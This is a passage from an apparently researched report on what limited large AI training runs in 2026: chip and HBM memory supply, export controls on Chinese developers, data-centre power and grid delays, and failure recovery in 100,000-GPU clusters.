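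It is hard to say whether wafers or memory held back more chips in 2026. Chiam and colleagues ranked 3 nm wafers as the main constraint, or close to it, while Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Evidence from the end of the year points to memory. Nvidia said in November that its latest supply deals were mainly for memory, and Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is cutting the memory on next year's flagship GPU because HBM is scarce and expensive. Nvidia has the largest HBM allocation, so smaller chip designers are probably in a worse position.

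### Why supply cannot jump

A chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, and TSMC cannot install more machines until it has more clean-room space, the dust-free halls where they stand. In the meantime it is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work and moving some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nm lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. The new fabs open too late to help before 2027:

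| New 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (TSMC's second fab there) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (TSMC's second fab there) | 2028 |

TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) gives the dates for the first Tainan fab and the Japanese one, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on TSMC's October call with investors, gives the others. A fab that starts volume production in June 2027 will ship its first accelerators around October because of the 16-week lead time.

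New fabs also need machines, and TSMC told investors in October that equipment was still in short supply. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, so a chip maker that cannot get one has to wait. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare how concentrated each step of the supply chain is. The index adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 when one company has the whole market. American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Cloud computing, where buyers can switch providers, scores 1,410.

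Memory production is hard to expand for a different reason. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, and the same companies make HBM and ordinary DRAM on the same kind of wafer. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is heading towards four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Each additional gigabyte of HBM therefore means about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which drives up the price of ordinary DRAM. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM was nearly as profitable as HBM, or more profitable, so memory makers had less reason to switch wafers to HBM unless AI companies paid more.

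Weak sales of phones and PCs would free only a limited number of wafers for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would release memory equal to nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand, and less after allowing for the higher defect rates that come with stacking. They expected shipments to fall by 10 to 15 per cent, and Samsung, at least, seemed to have planned for that already.

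### TSMC's spending and its outlook for 2027

In October, TSMC kept its 2026 capital spending budget at a record $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The company expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. It gave no figure for 2027, but analysts forecast $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the company had nearly 25 construction projects under way, including 13 fabs and packaging plants planned for Taiwan and five or six abroad.

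Most of this money will not produce wafers until 2028 or later. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), written after the same call. The company said demand still exceeded supply after accounting for its customers' finances and the electricity available to their data centres. It had sent staff to the United States to check on power and construction there.

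TSMC made these remarks while Asian chip shares were falling, so it had a reason to sound confident. But its record suggests that it expands cautiously. Its annual capacity growth has historically been in the middle to high single digits, and its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. If demand collapsed, TSMC would be left with empty fabs, while a shortage costs it only lost sales. This difference in risk helps explain why customers have begun to help pay for expansion.

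### Paying for a place in the queue

Chiam and colleagues found that when TSMC could not serve everyone in 2026, it put AI companies ahead of consumer electronics. AI chips are larger and need complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one, and AI companies are willing to commit to purchases years ahead.

Nvidia has made the largest known commitments. At the end of April 2026 it had promised its suppliers $119 billion for components and manufacturing capacity. Three months later the figure was $279 billion, and by 25 October it was $390 billion. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule:

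| Nvidia's financial year | Purchases committed |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to late January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 (to January 2028) | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Nvidia's $203 billion in commitments for one year is almost four times what the four large American designers together spent on chip components in 2025, although Nvidia's total may cover a wider range of parts. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It also announced new deals with SPIL, a packaging company, and with makers of substrates, the boards that packages sit on. These commitments are separate from Nvidia's guarantees on behalf of its customers.

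Because the fabs are already full, commitments to buy chips mostly determine who gets the 2027 output and do not by themselves increase it. Paying for new capacity can increase output, but only after the two or three years it takes to build a fab. Colette Kress of Nvidia said in November that the company might give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to speed up expansion. SK Hynix customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and even for the EUV machines to equip them.

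For a single training run, total supply matters less than a buyer's place in the queue. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 23 million H100s. Huang expects OpenAI's next model to use 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, which equal about 1 million H100s, or roughly 4 per cent of that supply. Google's TPUs are a second source of comparable scale. Broadcom, which helps to design and supply them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those chips equal 2 million H100s, twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. There are enough chips for a much larger run, but many customers want them, and most will use them for other work.

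The newest chips are much scarcer. Nvidia's Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter of production shipments. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack costs $7.8 million, which would mean about 2,600 racks, or some 185,000 GPUs, across all customers. Probably no developer had 100,000 of them by the end of October. Nvidia absorbed higher component prices in 2026 to honour existing orders, but it plans to raise its own prices in the financial year that starts in late January 2027.

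### Export controls and Chinese developers

Chinese companies cannot compete for this supply on the same terms. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and extended the restrictions to HBM in December 2024. It and its allies also control exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip designer, therefore relies on a separate supply chain. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, makes the logic dies without EUV machines, on a process with half the transistor density of TSMC's 3 nm process. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM.

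Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and the supply of memory limits which kinds it can make. About 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in volume. Another 430,000 will use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in, and 80,000 more will use other smuggled HBM. Only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Together they are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The foreign stockpile should run out during 2026, and Huawei's output could then stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM.

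After that, more memory would help Huawei less. Nvidia's lead in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost threefold to ninefold. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet demand for its chips in China and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

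Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how these limits affect a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, which indicate how much heat the computers give off and so how much power they use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, 286 megawatts in all. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested that some of the buildings were running, and Cottier and Bye concluded that three were in use.

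The images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held whatever mix Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. In a separate check, the power estimate came close to the 304 megawatts that the site's substation can deliver, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reported from the study.

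Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye put its computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in the United States, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million from the same month would make Horinger's share nearer 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) reports that the three working buildings supply 170 megawatts to their computers, which works out at about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A site full of Blackwell chips gets about 1,200. At Horinger's efficiency, China would need two and a half times the power for the same computation. Electricity does not explain the gap between the sites, because China has power to spare. It cannot yet make enough chips to use that power.

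At 35 per cent utilisation, Horinger could in theory finish a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, in about 206 days (118 to 464 days across the confidence interval). It would probably take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and other customers share the site. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

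Chinese developers therefore still seek Nvidia chips, either through smugglers or by renting them in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of the country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor, make up about a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, though it calls its numbers illustrative.

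On 16 November 2026, the United States moved to restrict this renting. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, and existing providers must obtain one within 90 days or face export restrictions. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips that only run recommendation systems, which ChinaTalk's writers consider a possible loophole. Its effect depends on how strictly officials enforce it. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of the rented computing that the rule stops sets China's frontier computing back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

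## Buildings, grid connections and electricity

American companies can buy far more accelerators than Chinese ones, but they do not always have the electricity to run them. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on emails that Amazon staff had written in August, when Amazon's cloud division was expecting $5 billion of Nvidia server racks that month and about $3 billion more every month for the foreseeable future. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) reports that some of Amazon's data centres had room for the racks but no electricity to run them, so the company was keeping finished racks in warehouses. One team had no clear way to move them into a data centre.

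The August delivery alone would need about 170 megawatts of power at $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, the price Epoch AI used in 2025, and each later month's delivery would need another 100. Amazon denied that it lacked a deployment plan, and a spokesperson called keeping finished hardware near its destination "best business practice", according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*. The emails do not show how many racks stood idle or for how long. Taking delivery early also makes sense in a shortage, because the chips may be sold out by the time a buyer's building is ready.

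Microsoft has had a similar problem to Amazon. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that his problem was a lack of "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling ready for servers. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need, according to Singh (2026), in *Explained*. Ed Zitron, a critic of AI spending, estimates that the industry has $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips in storage or without power. That is roughly two quarters of Nvidia's entire revenue, so it is best read as an upper bound.

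### How much power a cluster needs

A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. A rack of 72 GB300s, a version of Blackwell, can require 142 kilowatts, or about 1,970 watts per GPU, because it also holds ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Switches and storage elsewhere in the building add more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that data center's first cluster at 210 megawatts for the GPU servers and 239 megawatts for all the computing equipment. At that ratio, the total for each GB300, including switches and storage outside the rack, is about 2,250 watts.

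A site needs power for cooling and electrical losses as well as for computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates a site's total power by multiplying its computing load by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for most other owners. For the older H100, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 8.5-kilowatt peak of an eight-chip server, then adds cooling for the hottest conditions and a 5 per cent margin.

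| | H100 | Blackwell GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the server | 1,060 W | 1,970 W |
| With other computing equipment | not counted separately | 2,250 W |
| With cooling and losses | 1,310 W | 2,700–3,100 W |
| 100,000 chips | 131 MW | 270–310 MW |
| 1,000,000 chips | 1.3 GW | 2.7–3.1 GW |

The earlier cost estimate for a cluster of 100,000 H100s assumed 150 megawatts, which allows for more overhead. A GB300 needs at least twice as much power as an H100 but does about two and a half times as much computation.

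No site could run a million GB300s in November 2026. They would need 2,250 megawatts before cooling, while the largest AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 1,037. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Even the 400,000 Blackwell GPUs that Huang expects OpenAI to use for its next model would need about 900 megawatts, more than the 824 megawatts available at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

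### From land to a running hall

A developer needs land, local approval to build and, if it plans to burn gas on site, an air permit. It also applies to the local utility for a grid connection. The utility studies whether its power plants and lines can handle the new load, then builds whatever is missing. A substation at the site uses transformers to lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the buildings can use. Inside, contractors fit chillers, pumps and pipes for cooling, then install the racks, wire the network and test everything under load.

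| Step | Time | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval and air permits | 5 to 14 months in the two cases below | Grid application, equipment orders |
| Grid connection | 2 to 4 years in the main US markets | Everything before switch-on |
| Substation and transformers | Months to build, but often years to get transformers | Construction of the halls |
| Construction, from breaking ground to opening | 12 to 18 months | Grid connection, chip orders |
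| Cooling, racks, network and testing | About the last 5 months of construction | Work on the next hall |

New Mexico's environment department originally planned to spend five months on the air permits for one large site. The developer Cloudburst got county approval in Texas 14 months after announcing its project. Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* gives grid connection times, citing the property firm CBRE. Epoch AI assumes 150 days, or about five months, between a finished roof and first operation unless satellite images show that cooling or power is still missing.

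The grid connection usually determines when a data center can start operating. If a developer applies for one on the day construction begins, the halls could be ready in 18 months, but the power would take two to four years. Chip buyers often commit to purchases years ahead, so the racks can arrive after the halls are finished but before there is power to run them.

Sites that have power can still be delayed during construction. The neocloud Nebius planned a campus in New Jersey with DataOne, a developer that had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 the target was 100 megawatts by the end of the year. The shell went up remarkably fast, but suppliers delivered late and fitting the chillers took much longer than the building work. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), estimates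 from satellite images that only about 25 megawatts were running in mid-December. The first 50 megawatts were complete in January or February 2026, which the article still calls very fast. Labour is also short. An Amazon infrastructure manager told his team that the company would have to build housing in west Texas for plumbers and electricians during its projects there, which take two or three years.

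### Paying more for power that comes sooner

Newkirk and colleagues, engineers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, calculated in November 2026 how much a developer should pay to avoid the wait for a grid connection. They modelled a training site of 100,000 H100s at locations across the continental United States, with cooling load varying hourly with the weather. At each location they compared a grid connection with three ways of generating power on site: a gas plant with diesel backup, solar panels and batteries on alternating current, and solar panels and batteries on direct current. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the direct-current design avoids several wasteful conversions and cut energy costs by 18 per cent on average.

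Each on-site system had to meet the full load in at least 99 per cent of hours. The researchers assumed that solar takes two years to build, gas four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. They then charged each option for the time the chips would spend idle:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

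They valued computing lost while waiting for power at $2.40 per GPU-hour, the rental price of an H100, and discounted future costs and energy at 7 per cent a year. When they left out the cost of waiting, the grid was generally cheapest. When they included it, solar on direct current was cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in 15 per cent. If gas plants took three years to come online, solar was still cheapest in about 55 per cent of locations and gas in about 35 per cent.

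The high cost of waiting explains the result. At that price, a year without 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion. Solar power cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin of west Texas, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. For a cluster drawing 100 megawatts on average, the difference is just under $200 million a year, or about $2.2 billion over 25 years after discounting. Starting one year earlier roughly pays for that difference, and starting three years earlier easily does. In east Texas and Georgia, where grid power costs under six cents and takes about three years to arrive, the grid was the better option.

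The comparison is even more one-sided for a developer that cares mainly about its next model. The more expensive electricity would add about $85 million, or about 15 per cent, to the amortised cost of the 167-day run of 5×10^26 FLOP estimated earlier.

The full rental price of $2.40 an hour overstates the loss from waiting for a buyer that can delay its chip order. Such a buyer avoids the chips' loss in value, about $1.30 an hour by the amortised-cost formula, so it loses only about $1.10 an hour by waiting. Solar and the grid break even at $1.61 in the median location, so at $1.10 the grid would be the better choice in more than half the country. The full rental price is right for a company that already has the chips, as Amazon does, or that would lose its place in the queue by postponing. The waiting times are also uncertain, because they are based on how long new power plants waited to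 join the grid between 2018 and 2023, which may not match the wait for a data centre.

### Turbines, batteries and flexible connections

Many of the largest projects plan to generate their own power. Sites that plan to generate some or all of their power make up less than 10 per cent of large projects but nearly half of their announced capacity, according to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), an analysis by the research firm Sightline Climate. Gas is the usual fuel in Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming.

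Quoted waits for new gas turbines are four to seven years. Newkirk and colleagues reached their total of four years by adding 12 months of construction to a delivery time of 36 months, the fastest any maker reported. They assumed that 30 per cent of the 40 months of construction cannot start until the turbine arrives. A developer that can get mobile turbines, which arrive on trailers, waits much less. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, agreed in April to pay about $2 billion for mobile turbines and related equipment, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres. SpaceX had also ordered $925 million of other turbines for delivery through 2029.

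Batteries cannot replace a power plant for long, but they cover outages and smooth the load. During training, servers speed up and slow down together, and each one's power demand can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. Across a cluster, those swings can disturb the power supply to hospitals and other customers on the same grid. Battery supply is also limited. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that American developers still depend on Chinese batteries and transformers.

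A developer can also accept a flexible grid connection, agreeing to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. The utility then needs less spare capacity for the busiest hours. Texas now requires such terms from large new customers, along with proof that they control the site and a study fee of at least $100,000. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that raising a site's availability from 90 to 99 per cent of hours saves computing worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but that 99.9 per cent is not worth paying for anywhere. Their figures suggest that a training site can tolerate losing about 88 hours a year, but that losing a month would be expensive.

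In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests to connect from large customers, nearly five times the highest demand it has ever recorded. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of data-centre requests speculative.

### How xAI built Colossus so quickly

xAI's first site in Memphis, Colossus 1, took 122 days to build, and SpaceX's stock-market filing gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2. The usual time for a new 100-megawatt site is about two years, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*.

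Those counts leave out some of the work. In December 2023, six months before the public announcement, a company bought the disused factory that houses Colossus 1, according to Infrastructure Research's *The Factory That Changed Everything*. The building already had a roof, water and an 8-megawatt electricity supply. At Colossus 2, satellite images show workers clearing land at the end of February 2025 and the first cluster ready by mid-October, almost eight months later. Construction was still fast. The site's computing equipment could draw about 946 megawatts by June 2026, less than 16 months after work began, while Epoch AI found in 2025 that the largest American sites take one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

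xAI saved most of the time by not waiting for the grid. It built the Colossus 1 substation itself in 97 days, for $24 million, and put 35 gas turbines on the site. The cluster started up in July 2024. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power company, approved 150 megawatts of grid supply only in November. xAI later added 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries as backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. At Colossus 2 it again started beside an existing building. It put the gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, Epoch AI suggests.

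Other developers can copy parts of this, though few can find an empty factory with a power line or buy that many turbines. Build times are also falling more widely. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite study of 138 American projects, found that projects that do break ground now finish about five months faster than earlier ones.

### How much planned capacity is late

Wang's report of February 2026 concluded that 30 to 50 per cent of the data centre capacity expected in 2026 might be delayed. Sightline Climate was tracking 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Building takes 12 to 18 months, so most of the other 11 gigawatts could not open on time. In 2025, 26 per cent of the expected capacity was delayed. Many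 news outlets drew on the report when they stated that half of the data centres planned in the United States for 2026 would miss their dates or never open.

Sightline Climate (2026) describes these figures as global. The 30 to 50 per cent is a forecast of delays, not a count of cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues give Sightline's US figures as about 12 gigawatts due in 2026, with about 5 under construction.

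SemiAnalysis thinks even that is far too pessimistic. It counted more than 5 gigawatts that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building for themselves, and attributed most of the missing capacity to inexperienced developers who had announced sites without financing or equipment. Its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent over six months. SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has an interest in the dispute, but later satellite counts also show a great deal of building. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found 58 gigawatts under construction in the United States in November, including sites due in later years, compared with 65 already operating. Construction starts fell by 28 per cent in the third quarter, then recovered in October.

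The high rate of delay applies mainly to announced projects. At the end of 2025, only about a third of the 241 gigawatts of data center capacity planned in the United States was under active development, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in T&D World's *U.S. Data Center Development Faces New Challenges Amid Slowing Growth* (2026). Large AI companies' own sites are much more likely to open near their planned dates, though they can also be delayed.

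### Air permits and local opposition

A developer that burns gas to generate its own power may avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it needs an air pollution permit. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a plant that could emit 250 tons a year faces much stricter federal review. At Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico, the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, each with estimated emissions just below that limit. The state calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons a year and the other 388. After about 7,155 public comments, the state ordered a hearing and postponed its decision by three months.

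Oracle responded in April 2026 by switching from the turbines to fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. In June Oracle still promised its customer the first delivery in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029, while Epoch AI's November listing gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole site.

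The Colossus turbines caused similar disputes. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, appealed against the gas permit for Colossus 1. The owner, which calls itself SpaceXSI on its website, has agreed with Mississippi's environment department to remove all 69 mobile turbines there on a fixed timetable. The company says it is replacing them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant and wants to minimise the effect on nearby communities.

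By April 2026, politicians in at least 12 states had proposed a pause on new data centres. Maine's governor vetoed the first statewide ban, in a state with less than 5 megawatts planned. Following the November elections, nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and Cleanview estimates that those states hold 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. This weakens the argument of Knuhtsen and colleagues, who dismissed the state bills in June because most covered places with little planned construction. Most of the pledges apply to projects that have not broken ground, so they threaten sites planned for 2028 and later far more than those that could host a training run in 2027.

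## Making many accelerators work as one machine

A developer that has chips and the power to run them must still get the chips to train one model together, which requires them to exchange data constantly. Much of the gap between the chips' peak speed and the speed a run achieves comes from chips waiting for each other and from recovering after breakdowns. Both problems grow with the size of the cluster.

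### One training step

A large training run consists of hundreds of thousands of steps, each of which updates the model using one batch of text. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta organised this on 98,000 H100s. Meta divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192. Each group held a full copy, or replica, of a model with several trillion parameters and worked on its own share of the batch, an arrangement called data parallelism.

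One trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers fill 2,000 gigabytes, and even a B300 GPU has only 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so the GPUs in a replica also split the model among themselves. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers, the successive stages of calculation that the text passes through, and each GPU sends its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs split a single layer. Most of a layer's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, so each GPU multiplies one part and the GPUs combine their results before the next layer can start.

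Traffic between GPUs in the same model replica needs the fastest links. In Meta's cluster, a message took seven times as long to reach a GPU in another rack as one in the same rack, and 30 times as long to reach one in another building. Meta therefore kept each replica inside one building.

At the end of a step, each replica has its own gradients, which give the direction and size of the change for every parameter. The gradients differ because each replica read different text, so the replicas add them up to keep their copies of the model identical. The 12 GPUs that hold the same piece of the model form a ring, and each GPU cuts its gradients into 12 portions. In each round, it sends one portion to its neighbour and adds the portion it receives to its own. After 11 rounds, each GPU has the total for one portion, and another 11 rounds pass the totals to all 12. Then all the GPUs update their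 parameters and start the next step. A step took Meta about 20 seconds.

No GPU can start the next step until the totals arrive, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole cluster. Pradeep Vincent, an Oracle executive, said in Voice&Data's *Oracle Acceleron puts AI networking bottlenecks in focus* that a one-second delay across 100,000 GPUs wastes about 28 GPU-hours.

### Why accelerators run below their peak speed

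Meta's GPUs averaged about 450 trillion FLOP per second while training. That is 45 per cent of an H100's peak with 16-bit numbers, or 23 per cent if the run used 8-bit numbers. The rest of their capacity goes unused mainly because the chips are waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Computing speed is rising faster than communication speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, so a faster chip does not speed up training in proportion.

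Public benchmarks provide little evidence of how well the largest clusters work. The biggest entry in the November 2026 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, used 10,240 GPUs, while Colossus 2 has 550,000, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

Using more chips to finish a run in a fixed time means moving more data every second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient above about 2×10^28 FLOP because moving the data starts to take longer than the arithmetic. A run of that size would need 1.5 to 3 million Blackwell GPUs at 35 per cent utilisation. It would be at least ten times as large as any run finished by late 2026, so breakdowns are a more immediate problem.

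### How often a large cluster breaks down

An individual GPU is quite reliable. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from failures, puts the average time between failures for most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly ten years. But a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one fail about every hour, and many other parts can fail too.

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 remains an unusually detailed public record. Meta trained the largest model on 16,384 H100s, and faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, as *Chameleon* (2025) recounts. That is one interruption every three hours. Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate for a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, the two records can be scaled up to 100,000 chips:

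| Record | Time between interruptions | At the same rate per chip, with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta run, about 32,000 GPUs | about 2.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| Meta's own figure for 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

Meta's figure is worse than expected from either record. A cluster that size spans several buildings and has a more complicated network, which may explain part of the difference. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs, and by that rule the number of GPUs alone would not reduce it to 18 minutes.

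Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run. Faults in high-bandwidth memory accounted for 23 per cent, and faults in devices on the server's internal connections for 18 per cent. Numerical errors were harder to deal with, because a faulty machine can produce wrong results without reporting a problem. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by such errors to seven servers, but some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

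### What checkpoints cost

The standard protection against failures is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of the training program. After a failure, all the GPUs go back to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. Saving every few minutes wastes time, but saving only once an hour can mean repeating a lot of work after a failure.

Suppose that a save takes S minutes, failures come every M minutes on average, and the run saves every T minutes. Saving then takes a share S/T of the time. A failure costs half an interval of repeated work on average, which is a share T/2M. The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal:

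best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

share of time lost ≈ √(2 × time to save ÷ average time between failures)

Engineers call the formula for the interval the Young–Daly formula. With saves that take one minute and the Llama 3 failure rate, it gives:

| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 186 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
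| Time spent saving | 5% | 13% |
| Time spent repeating work | 5% | 13% |
| Total loss | 10% | 26% |

The loss is proportional to the square root of the time each save takes, so cutting that time from one minute to six seconds would reduce the loss at 100,000 chips from 26 to 8 per cent.

The calculation leaves out restart time. *SPARe* gives a version of the formula that includes it, and with a ten-minute restart the best interval at 100,000 chips rises from 8 to about 10 minutes. The restart itself wastes much more time than a badly chosen interval would, because it takes ten minutes out of every 30, a third of the cluster's time.

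Salpekar and colleagues found that recovering from a failure took ten minutes with 98,000 GPUs, even after considerable work to shorten it. Finding a replacement GPU could take up to five minutes unless spares were standing by. Re-establishing the network connections took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took minutes rather than the usual 20 seconds because the program had to load data and prepare its code again. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute recovery leaves only eight minutes, or 44 per cent of the time, for training.

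Even 44 per cent is optimistic, because it leaves out the repeated work. Meta normally saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If the whole cluster had to go back to the last checkpoint every 18 minutes, it would lose most of its progress.

### Keeping the rest of the cluster running

Meta restarts only the replica that contains the failed GPU. The other 11 keep training with a slightly smaller batch. When the failed replica is ready, it copies the current model directly from healthy GPUs while they train the next step. At the end of that step it contributes gradients of zero, so the normal gradient exchange brings it up to date with the others without changing the result.

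To test this, Meta deliberately killed one replica in a run on 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the cluster would stop completely for three minutes per failure instead of ten, and run on 11 of its 12 replicas for the other seven. With a failure every 18 minutes, that gives:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80 per cent

In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when the replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. Two problems, one of them a software bug, caused half of the three-minute stall. The 80 per cent figure assumes fixes for both, which Meta had not yet tested at full size. With the stalls Meta measured, the figure is about 72 per cent.

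The gain also depends on the failure rate. The 32,000-GPU run suggests that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail only once every 50 minutes. At that rate, ordinary restarts would leave 80 per cent of the time for training, before counting repeated work, and Meta's method would raise that to 93 per cent.

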